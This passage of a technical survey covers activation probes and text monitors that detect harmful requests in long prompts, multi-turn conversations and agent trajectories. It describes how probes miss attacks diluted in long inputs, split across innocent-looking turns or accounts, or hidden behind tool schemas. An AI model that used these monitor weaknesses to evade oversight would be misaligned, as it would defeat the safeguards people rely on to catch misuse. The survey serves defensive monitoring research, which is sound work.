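Let *p*, the chance of a false alarm on each window, be 1 in 100,000, which would be an excellent rate for almost any classifier. An input with 1,000 windows then triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and an input with 100,000 windows 63% of the time. Keeping the rate at 1% for the longer input would require a *p* of about 1 in 10 million.

Windows in real inputs are not independent. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, and a document about network security may contain hundreds of suspicious passages while a cookbook contains none. False alarms therefore cluster in certain inputs, and the overall rate still rises, but more slowly than the formula predicts. The false alarms will be concentrated among users who work with sensitive material.

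A developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but the probe then misses requests with moderate scores. Averaging within a window also helps, because one odd token is no longer enough to trigger a flag. In the table above, a stray token scoring +6 triggers the maximum and the faster moving average but not the rolling window or the slower moving average.

### Cyberattack requests in million-token prompts

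Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on inputs nearly as long as a Gemini model can accept. Their probes are trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set they list contains 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It contains no long prompts, and the researchers used none to set the thresholds either.

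To make long benign prompts, the researchers took ordinary coding requests from user traffic, had Gemini suggest related public code repositories, and put the code before or after the request. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in much the same way from harmful requests, which they placed at the start of the prompt, at the end, or just before the last repository. Many of these harmful requests also appeared among the short training prompts, so the researchers removed the overlapping ones, which left 436 of the original 2,147 long attacks.

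Apart from the linear baselines, the probes first pass each activation through a small neural network. They then score it with several sets of weights, called heads, and add up the results. Kramár and colleagues introduced two new designs. MultiMax takes the maximum separately for each head:

$$S_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of the small network for token $j$. The other design combines attention with a rolling window. It computes an attention-weighted average over 10 tokens at a time and takes the highest one, so tokens compete for weight only with their neighbours. The researchers selected a probe of this second design for their further experiments.

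| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% |
| Rolling attention window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
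| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% |

The linear mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, as the dilution example predicts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged no long benign prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks, which contradicts a statement in their paper that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs.

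The designs based on a maximum caught almost every long attack, but several raised too many false alarms. Twenty-head MultiMax flagged 82% of the benign prompts. A probe trained with ordinary attention and then scored with maxima caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts. The token scores therefore contained the information needed to catch the attacks, and averaging had obscured it.

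The selected probe avoided both failures. Its false positive rate was 1.23%, or 10 of the 812 long benign prompts, compared with 110 for the moving average. If the windows were independent, a rate that low across 900,000 windows would imply about one false alarm per 70 million windows. The probe is unlikely to be that accurate, so windows in real text are probably far from independent.

Small differences in the column for missed long attacks mean little. All the percentages except the one for the probe trained on long prompts match whole numbers of misses out of 231, which suggests that the selected probe missed seven attacks and the moving average missed four. The gap between 99% and 3% is far too large to be due to chance.

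Some of the mean probe's failure may come from a shift in scores, as in the earlier tests on unfamiliar datasets. Averaging pushes the scores of all long inputs towards the score of ordinary text, so a threshold chosen on short prompts is too high. AUROC on the long prompts would show how much of the failure this shift explains, but Kramár and colleagues do not report it. Whatever the cause, a developer who applies one threshold to all traffic would miss the attacks.

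The comparison also changes more than the aggregation rule, because the linear probes lack the small neural network. The researchers acknowledge that their training setup suited larger probes. On 12 public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached 0.94. Better training might therefore reduce the moving average's false alarms. A longer memory might too, because one extreme token can dominate the average when α is 0.5.

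A second set of results uses thresholds chosen to give fewer false alarms, which makes the comparison fairer. At these thresholds, the moving average missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 4.19% of long benign prompts. A rolling-attention probe scored with MultiMax also missed 4.76% but flagged only 0.49%. The selected probe flagged 0.37% but missed 9.96%, so its 3% miss rate depends on a threshold that gives more false alarms.

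Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at variants of MultiMax on its own. The best one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long benign prompts at the main threshold. The search used some long prompts to compare candidates, so this design did not come from short data alone.

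### Training on long prompts

The attention probe's miss rate fell from 88% to 1.3% when its training included long prompts, and the probe flagged only 1.17% of long benign prompts. Attention can therefore handle a million tokens if training makes its weights extreme enough.

Training on long prompts costs 22 times as much as training on short ones, according to Kramár and colleagues. Probe training is normally cheap because a developer can save the activations once and load them all into memory. This is impossible with long prompts. If each activation has 4,000 numbers stored in two bytes each, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt take up 8 gigabytes. The researchers had to build a system that moved the data in and out of the accelerators' memory during training.

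A large developer may still be able to afford 22 times a small cost. The increase matters more when the developer wants to try thousands of designs, as in the AlphaEvolve search, or retrain often as new attacks appear. The rolling-window design gets most of the benefit when trained on short prompts alone.

These results concern input length, not the behaviour of agents. Each long attack contains one explicit request that would be recognisable as harmful on its own, surrounded by unrelated code. The inputs include no tool results, developing plans or actions by the model. The probe only has to find the harmful passage, so the results don't show whether it can infer harm from a combination of harmless ones. The selected probe did miss 26% of multi-turn attacks. The long benign prompts were ordinary programming requests, and a security engineer's repository full of exploit code would be a harder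 test for false alarms.

### Streaming probes for weapons-related exchanges

Legitimate microbiologists and would-be attackers use many of the same terms. If a probe for chemical and biological weapons judges an input by its highest token score, it may therefore flag the input just because it names a pathogen.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes probes that score an exchange while the model is still replying, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the raw scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, because otherwise one spuriously high token score could flag the whole exchange. When running the probes, they use an exponential moving average instead, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

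Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe must judge every position. Suppose two conversations open with the same question about growing bacteria, and only one goes on to ask about a weapon. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently finds it:

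$$L = \sum_{t} w_t \,\ell(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar{z}_k/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the window average ending at token $t$, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the logistic regression loss from the previous section without its penalty term. With τ = 1, a position scoring +4 has about 3,000 times the weight of one scoring −4, so the harmless opening hardly affects the loss. The loss also heavily penalises a confident alarm anywhere in a benign exchange. In tests on roughly 7,000 attempts to obtain weapons information, cut to at most 20,000 tokens, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

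*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes false alarms to this weighting. Because training concentrates on the highest-scoring windows, a probe can do well by recognising a few salient terms, and it then flags benign text that contains them. Adding benign scientific examples to the training data had not fully solved the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier probe flags a novelist's question about whether "Neo-Ebola" sounds too derivative as the name of a fictional disease.

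He and colleagues made two changes. The first is to train on the average of the *K* highest windows, with *K* set to 8:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar{z}_t$$

The second change penalises uneven scores in benign exchanges. It computes the variance of the window scores, giving more weight to windows that look harmful:

$$V = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar{z}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar{z}_t/\tau_s)$$

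where μ is the average of the window scores with the same weights, and $\tau_s$ controls how sharply the weights favour high-scoring windows. A benign text in which one term produces a sharp peak has a large *V*, so training pushes the peak down. He and colleagues leave harmful exchanges out of the penalty because real evidence of harm may appear in separate places, such as a request near the beginning and details much later. Applying the penalty to those exchanges as well generally made the probes worse.

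A single extreme token score can raise all eight windows that the top-*K* rule selects, because the windows advance one token at a time and a token belongs to 16 consecutive windows. If the surrounding tokens score −1, a token scoring +30 lifts each of these windows to about +0.9. The rule therefore does not require eight separate pieces of evidence, although He et al. present it as requiring several windows to support a prediction jointly. Its benefit must come partly from how it changes training.

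### Results and remaining false alarms

The benefit is nevertheless large on biological data. He et al. report a 35.55% gain in the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate over the earlier streaming probe. This is probably in percentage points, because their 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC, from 65.35% to 82.15% on Llama-3.1-8B, is in percentage points. Log-space AUROC is in effect the average catch rate across false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with equal weight on each tenfold range. The top-*K* rule alone raised it to 78.83%, so the variance penalty contributed less. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4% to 98.2%, which again shows how poorly it can reflect performance at strict thresholds.

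The benign test data strongly affected the results. He and colleagues built their own version of Google DeepMind's rolling attention probe and tested it on Llama. When the benign examples were ordinary chats, this version had a log-space AUROC of 93%, close to the new probe's 96%. When both the harmful and benign examples were conversations about biology, its score fell to 20% and the new probe's fell to 68%. A window that works well on code repositories may therefore fail in a field where harmless and harmful texts share a vocabulary.

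The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On chemical weapons, the new probe beat the earlier one by about two to three points on the three main models. On the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, which are shorter and less specialised, it gained about one point or less and did not beat the best other probe.

He and colleagues also tested how much weight the moving average should give to earlier tokens once the probe is in use. An α of 0.1 worked best among the values they tried, and performance declined steadily as they raised it to 0.7. This fits the earlier example, in which a slower average is barely affected by a stray token but still responds fully to a sustained passage. If α is very small, however, the average dilutes high scores, as the mean does.

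Most probes use a token's vector after a layer has updated it. He et al. also tried using the update itself, from either the attention part of the layer or the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. On chemical weapons, using feed-forward outputs raised log-space AUROC by 7 to 12 points over using the updated vector, a larger gain than the new aggregation rule produced.

To test the effect of vocabulary directly, the researchers generated 448 clearly innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to fix a typo, using 64 terms associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these than on the main biological tests. The new probe still beat the earlier one by 1.5 AUROC points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. The performance of a language model fine-tuned as a classifier fell by a similar amount, so the problem is not limited to small probes.

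Most of the probes also flagged people asking for strategy advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. He et al. report that their method still performs worse in long professional conversations, where sustained technical discussion can look like malicious planning. Requiring consistent evidence doesn't help when benign text contains dangerous terms throughout.

Their weapons-related exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens. The long prompts in the Gemini study were roughly 300 times as long but contained mostly ordinary code. Neither study measured false alarms on inputs that are both very long and full of sensitive vocabulary, such as the record of an agent that spent a week helping a security team test its own network.

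## Harm spread across turns and steps

The aggregation rules in the previous section help a probe detect a harmful passage in a long input. But when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, the input may not contain a harmful passage.

### Why no aggregation rule is enough

Suppose a probe's threshold is 0 and no token in a harmful session scores above −0.5. The mean, the maximum, a rolling window and an attention-weighted average cannot exceed the highest token score, so none of them raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold helps only if benign sessions score lower than the harmful one.

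Adding up the scores would let weak evidence accumulate, but a sum ignores how the steps relate to each other. For example, an agent might come across a saved password on one machine and later log in to a database, using either that password or one the administrator supplied. If each token's score depended only on the wording of its own step, both sessions would get the same scores, so any formula for combining them would give the same result.

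A probe can still work because the model computes the activation at the login step from all the preceding text. If the model has connected the password to its source and represents the login as part of a theft, a token at that step may score high, and even the simple maximum would catch it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that no classifier can resolve such cases from the current request alone, and that a defence needs information about earlier requests. The activations can supply that information within one session.

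This requires the model to represent the accumulated purpose, and to do so along a direction the probe has learned. The evidence on the first requirement is mixed. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a chat-trained harmfulness probe to the stages of a research agent. The probe scored the search stage as neutral, the middle stage near its decision boundary, and the final writing stage as clearly harmful. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that by the last turn of chat conversations that escalate gradually, models represented their own harmful replies as closer to benign text than to harmful text. The representations were different when the model was given only the last turn, so the earlier turns had changed how it represented the reply. A probe trained on short prompts would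 probably miss such replies.

There is less evidence on the second requirement. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) used only 100 labelled examples per class to find a direction for harmful intent in each of 12 models. But the direction depended heavily on how the researchers extracted the activations. At the same layer, the direction fitted on the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one fitted on maxima over all tokens. A direction learned at the end of short prompts may therefore be the wrong one for a token in the middle of a session. The study leaves multi-turn conversations as an open question.

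### Escalating conversations in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack classifiers on synthetic conversations that begin with benign or ambiguous security questions and become explicitly malicious over several turns. They also tested hard negatives, conversations that develop similarly but never become malicious. The probes' training data included examples of both kinds, but the researchers used neither to set the thresholds.

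| Classifier | Escalating attacks missed | Benign look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Attention | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Rolling attention window (selected) | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Rolling attention, scored with MultiMax | 22.01% | 11.48% |
| Linear, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 20.85% | 13.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 13.51% | 19.67% |

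The selected probe's miss rate was about three times as high on these attacks as on short ones. The moving average missed few of these attacks, but it flagged three quarters of the benign conversations, compared with 17% of short benign security prompts. A longer conversation about security has more chances to produce a single extreme token score that triggers the alarm.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text, missed 35 of 259 attacks, while the selected probe missed 68. Flash also flagged 12 of 61 benign conversations, while the probe flagged 7. These counts are inferred from the reported percentages. The difference in false alarms could easily be chance. The difference in missed attacks is much harder to explain by chance, although some of it may reflect the classifiers' different thresholds. Even Flash, a full language model, missed more than an eighth of the attacks, so the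 difficulty is not limited to probes.

These conversations are also easier than many real cases, because each attack ends with an explicitly malicious request. A probe could catch all of them by recognising the last few turns, without combining information across turns. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a probe would detect misuse by a user who never states the goal.

### Tracking changes in an agent's activations

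Wang and colleagues studied how representations change over a trajectory and tested attacks in which each turn is permissible in isolation. Their monitor, DART, divides the trajectory into segments, each containing a new user message or tool result and whatever the agent wrote since the previous message or result. After each segment, it reads the activation of the last token at a fixed layer.

Let $h_0$ be the activation after the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and $h_{i+1}$ the activation after segment $i$. The monitor scores the change produced by each segment along a direction $u$ and keeps a running total:

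$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i)\cdot u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0)\cdot u$$

The activations in between cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and latest activations. This makes DART a linear probe on the latest token, with the starting score subtracted. DART keeps no separate record of the steps in between, so it can work only if the model's current activation contains information about the session as a whole.

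Wang and colleagues found the direction by taking the difference between the mean activation changes in harmful and benign trajectories. This direction separates the two classes, but the method doesn't ensure that an ordinary step scores 0. In one test on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the average benign step scored −12.7. Five such steps lower the total by more than 60, so a harmful step that follows must add more than that to bring the total above its starting point.

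The researchers corrected this by removing the part of the direction that lies along the average benign change. If $w$ is the original direction and $m$ is the average benign change scaled to length 1, the corrected direction is

$$u = w - (w \cdot m)\,m$$

They then removed the main directions in which benign changes vary, and rescaled the result. These directions mostly reflected whether a segment came from the user or a tool, and which tool. The average benign change mostly reflected how far the session had progressed.

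The correction mattered most on ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise benign trajectories. The trajectories averaged 6.7 segments, of which 1.8 contained such an instruction. Across six open models, the correction raised AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.90–0.98, and the catch rate from 7–40% to 60–85%. None of the 40 benign trajectories per model triggered a false alarm, but the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent. On Qwen3-8B, the correction did not make the direction any better at identifying individual planted instructions, so the improvement came from removing ordinary drift from the total.

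MT-AgentRisk is closer to deliberate misuse. It splits a harmful task into user turns that are each permissible on their own, and pairs each attack with a benign conversation that uses the same tools. DART flagged every attack on all six models, and its false positive rate averaged 12%, ranging from 0% to 28%. When DART flags a conversation, it adds a reminder to the agent's context. With these reminders, the agents complied with 25% of the attacks, compared with 84% without the monitor.

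The perfect catch rate is weaker evidence of accumulation than it seems. The attacks average only 3.2 user turns, and many of the flags came after the first turn, when nothing had yet accumulated. The models may already have predicted where the task was heading. But Wang and colleagues fitted the direction on 30 harmful and 30 benign trajectories from the same benchmark, so it may also reflect how that benchmark's attacks are written. A word-counting classifier trained on the same trajectories would help distinguish these explanations.

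The researchers also tested the uncorrected direction on a conversational set without tools, where harmful and benign conversations share a topic and the attacks average five user turns. On five of the models it caught 92% to 100% of the successful attacks. On the sixth, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught 14%, although the same method caught every MT-AgentRisk attack on that model. A method that works on one model and one kind of attack may therefore fail on another combination.

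*NeuroFilter* (2026) describes a guard against privacy violations by agents. The guard's single-turn probe can fail when every prompt is harmless on its own, so the guard also measures how the activation changes from turn to turn.

### The harmless-command control

Wang and colleagues tested a monitor on Qwen3-8B that used a direction fitted on prompt injection. As a control, they put a harmless command in the wrapper that normally surrounds a malicious planted instruction. The monitor flagged 98% of these harmless commands, compared with 100% of the malicious ones. It flagged no long benign passages that lacked a command, so it was not reacting to length. At its working threshold, it mainly detected planted instructions, whether or not they were malicious.

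The activations did contain some information about harm. With the wrapper kept the same, a new direction trained to separate malicious from benign goals scored 0.97 on average on goals left out of its training, where 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.89 when the benign goals involved actions similar to the malicious ones. The original direction had learned the difference between wrappers, which was easier to pick up, much as chat probes learn the wording of harmful prompts.

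This control covers only one model and a direction trained on injection, so it doesn't establish what the monitor detects on MT-AgentRisk. A comparable test for deliberate misuse would use benign tasks split into steps as the attacks are, with similar commands and a similar amount of sensitive vocabulary.

The method was much weaker when the harm lay in an agent's own unsafe tool calls, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on the more capable models. Wang and colleagues expect it to be weak on AgentHarm too, because the user states the harmful request at the start and nothing accumulates, but they have not tested this. A probe trained on short prompts should detect those requests more easily, so the two kinds of monitor might complement each other.

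### MTAG-Probe

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) introduced MTAG-Probe, which estimates whether a conversation is unsafe and identifies the user turns responsible. It reads the conversation's text through its own encoder, ModernBERT-large, and has no access to the monitored model's activations, so it is not an activation probe despite its name. Its results are still useful here because they show how well a classifier trained on multi-turn attacks transfers to new ones.

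On its own test set, which is mostly synthetic, MTAG-Probe found 78.6% of the unsafe conversations at a false positive rate of 5.5%. It did much worse on three outside sets:

| Attack set | Harmful conversations | MTAG-Probe | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 8,057 | 45.2% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| CoSafe | 1,400 | 33.1% | 23.5% | 29.5% |
| MHJ | 537 | 16.8% | 35.2% | 28.9% |

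The percentages are the shares of attacks detected. Geometry comes from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), which is about attacks that split harm across turns. MHJ consists of jailbreaks by human testers, and MTAG-Probe did worse on it than both general safety classifiers.

The researchers ran this test only on harmful conversations, so the false positive rate on benign conversations from outside sources is unknown. On 587 benign conversations written to resemble unsafe ones, MTAG-Probe's false positive rate was 20.4%. Part of the drop in detection may come from the test format, because the outside conversations stopped at the user's last message, while the training conversations included the assistant's replies.

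An ablation raises doubts about whether MTAG-Probe needs to combine evidence across turns to detect an attack. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the component that lets each turn's representation draw on the other turns, average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful examples above benign ones, rose from 94.5% to 97.5%. Individual turns in this test set evidently contained enough evidence to classify most conversations.

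However, most of that evidence was in earlier messages, not the last one. Deleting the 15% of user words that MTAG-Probe ranked as most important changed 48.4% of its decisions on unsafe conversations to safe. Deleting words only from before the last user message still changed 35.7%, while deleting words only from the last message changed 2.2%. A monitor that read only the latest request would therefore miss most of the evidence, though a monitor may not need to work out how the turns fit together.

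### When a monitor raises the alarm

A correct verdict on a whole trajectory may come too late to prevent harm. Pramod and colleagues therefore measure where a monitor's first alarm falls. Their harm window begins when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the step that achieves the user's goal. If $E$ is the first of these messages, $O_{\text{exec}}$ the second and $t^*$ the message at which the monitor first raises an alarm, the monitor gets credit only if

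$$E \le t^* \le O_{\text{exec}}$$

In the phishing example described earlier, the window runs from message 25, where the agent commits to sending the email, to message 68, where it sends the stolen data to the attacker. The window is usually much shorter, with a median of ten messages for decomposition attacks.

All 17 monitors in the benchmark read text and have no access to activations. The table shows results for four of them, all using the language model Gemma 4 26B, on decomposition attacks.

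| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Attacks caught | First alarm inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the requests together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations from the conversation so far | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

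The last two columns allow a false positive rate of up to 10%. The monitor with the highest AUROC had the worst timing in the table, and even the monitor with the best timing raised its first alarm inside the window only half the time. These timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. When they chose thresholds on separate data, the share of first alarms inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

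Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. In a sample of 21 early alarms, many fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one case the conversation so far contained nothing harmful. Some of the others were only slightly early, and allowing four extra messages before the window raised the monitors' credit by 14 to 27 points. The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model chose it, and in a check on 40 trajectories, a second model picked exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

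An early alarm can prevent more harm than a late one when the user really is planning an attack. A developer who sends flagged sessions to a human reviewer might welcome an early alarm, but one who automatically blocks the agent would need clearer evidence.

The monitor given only the agent's current message did surprisingly well. The user's requests look innocent, but the agent's own messages and tool calls often reveal what it is doing. This suggests a probe should also score the tokens the agent writes, which Kramár and colleagues left to future work. The benefit may be smaller with other agents, because a single Gemma model wrote all the agent messages in the benchmark and may describe its actions more openly than most.

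The same measure would suit a probe, since with a maximum or a moving average the system can update the score at every token and record when it first crosses the threshold. Wang and colleagues measured something similar on ASEval, where 84% to 87% of the runs that their corrected monitor flagged crossed the threshold at or after the first planted instruction. The remaining alarms came while the trajectory was still benign, but a catch rate for the whole trajectory counts them as successes.

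### Harm divided among accounts

Activations can carry evidence forward only within one context. Monitors that score one context at a time miss most of the harm when it is divided among separate accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that pooling weak evidence across accounts caught such attacks about 30% earlier.

Pooling adds false alarms, since unrelated benign requests can look harmful when grouped together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* argues that if attack requests and benign ones are indistinguishable in content and in how they arrive, stronger protection necessarily blocks more benign users. A probe could supply the scores for a pooling system with little compute, but only if the pieces of an attack score at least slightly higher than ordinary work.

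## How tools change what the model represents

When a model runs as an agent, its context includes tool descriptions and the results of tool calls, which are absent from the short prompts used to train the probe. This added text can change the activations the probe uses, even if the user's request stays the same. A probe trained on harmful text could miss an openly harmful request if the tools weaken the signal. It could also miss a harmful tool call in a conversation with no harmful messages, if the model represents unsafe tool use along a direction the probe never learned.

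### Trajectories that differ only in the called tool

Jiao and Anderson isolated the harm in an action by comparing pairs of trajectories with the same wording. Their pairs for unsafe tool use come from TraceSafe, a benchmark that turns benign trajectories into unsafe ones. The trajectories in each pair contain identical messages and end in an identical tool call, and differ only in the schema of the called tool. A schema is a structured description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments, which the developer puts in the model's context so that the model can call the tool.

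In one pair, a user has given the agent Twitter login details so that it can post a summary. In the benign trajectory, the login tool's arguments are named "username" and "password", and the schema describes both. In the unsafe trajectory, they are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so nothing in the schema shows which one is the password. The other 31 tool schemas are the same in both trajectories.

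The pairs for harmful content come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations between users and tool-using agents. The two trajectories in each of these pairs have the same scenario and tools, but the agent behaves differently. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent declines in one trajectory and explains how to arm the drone in the other. There are 180 pairs for unsafe tool use and 258 for harmful content.

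At each layer, Jiao and Anderson took the difference of means between the unsafe and safe trajectories' last-token activations. They fitted this direction on four fifths of the pairs and scored the remaining fifth, rotating until they had scored every pair. To evaluate the scores they used rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i^{+} > s_i^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^{+} = s_i^{-})\right]$$

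Here $s_i^{+}$ and $s_i^{-}$ are the scores of the unsafe and safe members of pair $i$, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Rank accuracy is an easier test than AUROC because it only compares trajectories within a pair. Suppose three safe trajectories score 1, 5 and 9, and their unsafe partners score 1.1, 5.1 and 9.1. Rank accuracy is a perfect 1.0, but AUROC is only 0.67, and no single threshold would separate the two groups. A high rank accuracy is evidence that the activations contain information distinguishing safe from unsafe trajectories, but a working monitor also needs a threshold that holds across pairs.

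Jiao and Anderson tested three open safety classifiers, known as guard models: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG, which was trained specifically on agent trajectories. They scored each guard's output by how strongly it favoured the label "unsafe" over "safe". All three guards had a rank accuracy above 0.7 on harmful content, but were at or below chance on unsafe tool use.

The activations separated unsafe trajectories from safe ones much better. Rank accuracy for unsafe tool use reached 0.94 inside the guards and 0.98 inside two general models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the last layer, which produces the output. For harmful content, the best layer of Qwen3-4B reached only 0.73, probably because those pairs differ in many ways besides harm.

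A direction could reach 0.98 by detecting a badly written schema anywhere in the context. To check this, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. On Qwen3-4B, the direction ranked these control trajectories above the unedited ones only 54% of the time, close to chance. It ranked the unsafe trajectories above the controls 96% of the time, although both contained a degraded schema. The activation at the end of the trajectory therefore reflects how the call relates to its own tool's schema, which counting suspicious words could not capture.

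### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

In both general models, the cosine similarity between the directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use was close to zero through most layers. To test whether this was because one of the directions was mostly noise, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each risk into halves and fitted a direction on each half. The similarity between directions for the same risk reached 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, so noise does not explain the near-zero result.

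A linear probe along the harmful-content direction would thus give nearly the same score, on average, to the safe and unsafe versions of the Twitter login, because changes at right angles to the probe's weights do not affect its score. Jiao and Anderson also tested each direction, without refitting it, on pairs of the other kind. In all three guards, each direction ranked those pairs less accurately than pairs of its own kind. The activation direction that raises a guard's "unsafe" output was clearly aligned with the harmful-content direction but hardly at all with the unsafe-tool-use direction, which fits the guards' failure on the tool-use pairs.

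The two sets of pairs come from different benchmarks, which could explain some of the difference between the directions. Jiao and Anderson also ran a test within ATBench, a single collection of agent trajectories. They removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from benign ones, then fitted a separate direction for each risk. These directions had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same risk and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

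The procedure itself may produce the low scores, so they are weaker evidence against transfer than they appear. If the removed direction is a difference of means, removing it makes the average unsafe activation equal to the average benign one. If the mean for tool-use trajectories then falls on one side of the benign mean, the mean for harmful-content trajectories must fall on the other, so a direction fitted on one risk will rank the other below benign behaviour. The test does show that activations distinguish the two kinds of trajectory, but it is weak evidence of how a real harmful-content probe would do on unsafe tool use, because that probe would still include the shared direction.

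The TraceSafe pairs are the closest available test of whether a direction learned from harmful text also detects harmful actions, because they change whether the action is safe while keeping every message the same. However, the harmful-content direction in this comparison comes from simulated agent conversations, not short chat prompts.

Missing schema information is also a narrow case of misuse. The user in the Twitter example has done nothing wrong, and the danger comes from a poorly documented tool. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may use a fully documented tool, and the pairs cannot show how a model represents that login. Jiao and Anderson also did not rerun the trajectories after the edits, so the "unsafe" label refers to a hazard, not an observed accident.

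Jiao and Anderson's classification suggests that deliberate misuse includes both harmful content and unsafe tool use. They place harmful task requests and jailbreaks under harmful content, unauthorized access and data theft under unsafe tool use, and fraud and credential abuse under both. A single linear probe can still cover both categories if its training data does. They trained one on six benchmarks of agent trajectories and found that 23 of the activation's 2,560 numbers contributed half of its response to unsafe tool use but only 11% of its response to harmful content.

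### Harms visible only across several screens

All of this depends on the model connecting the relevant information. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screens, on tasks whose harm is apparent only when the agent combines information from several screens. Open-weight models carried out the harm in 71% to 92% of these tasks without a reasoning step, and in 18% to 52% with one. When the user's instruction included a sentence describing the hazard, the rate for general-purpose models fell to between 1% and 22%.

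The models could evidently recognise the hazard when someone stated it, but often did not act on it when they had to work it out. If they never connected the screens, a probe would have nothing to detect. But their behaviour does not reliably show whether they made the connection, since the guard models' outputs were at chance on unsafe tool use even though their activations separated the pairs well. The models' improvement with reasoning suggests that a probe might do better on activations taken after the model has reasoned about the next step.

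### Tool schemas weaken the chat-trained direction

When the user openly asks for something harmful, the question is whether the harmfulness signal persists once tools are in the context. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 400 harmful requests from a dataset of tool-use scenarios and had a language model make each one benign with minimal changes. They fitted a difference of means on 70% of the pairs in chat format and tested it on the rest. Following earlier work, they call the result a refusal direction, but it is also a simple chat-trained harmfulness probe because it contrasts harmful with benign requests.

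They then presented the same held-out requests as agent inputs, adding one component at a time. The table shows AUROC values. Each of the first four rows keeps the additions from the rows above, and the last three are controls.

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Adding a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
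| Adding instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Adding the tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat format, padded to the length of the full agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
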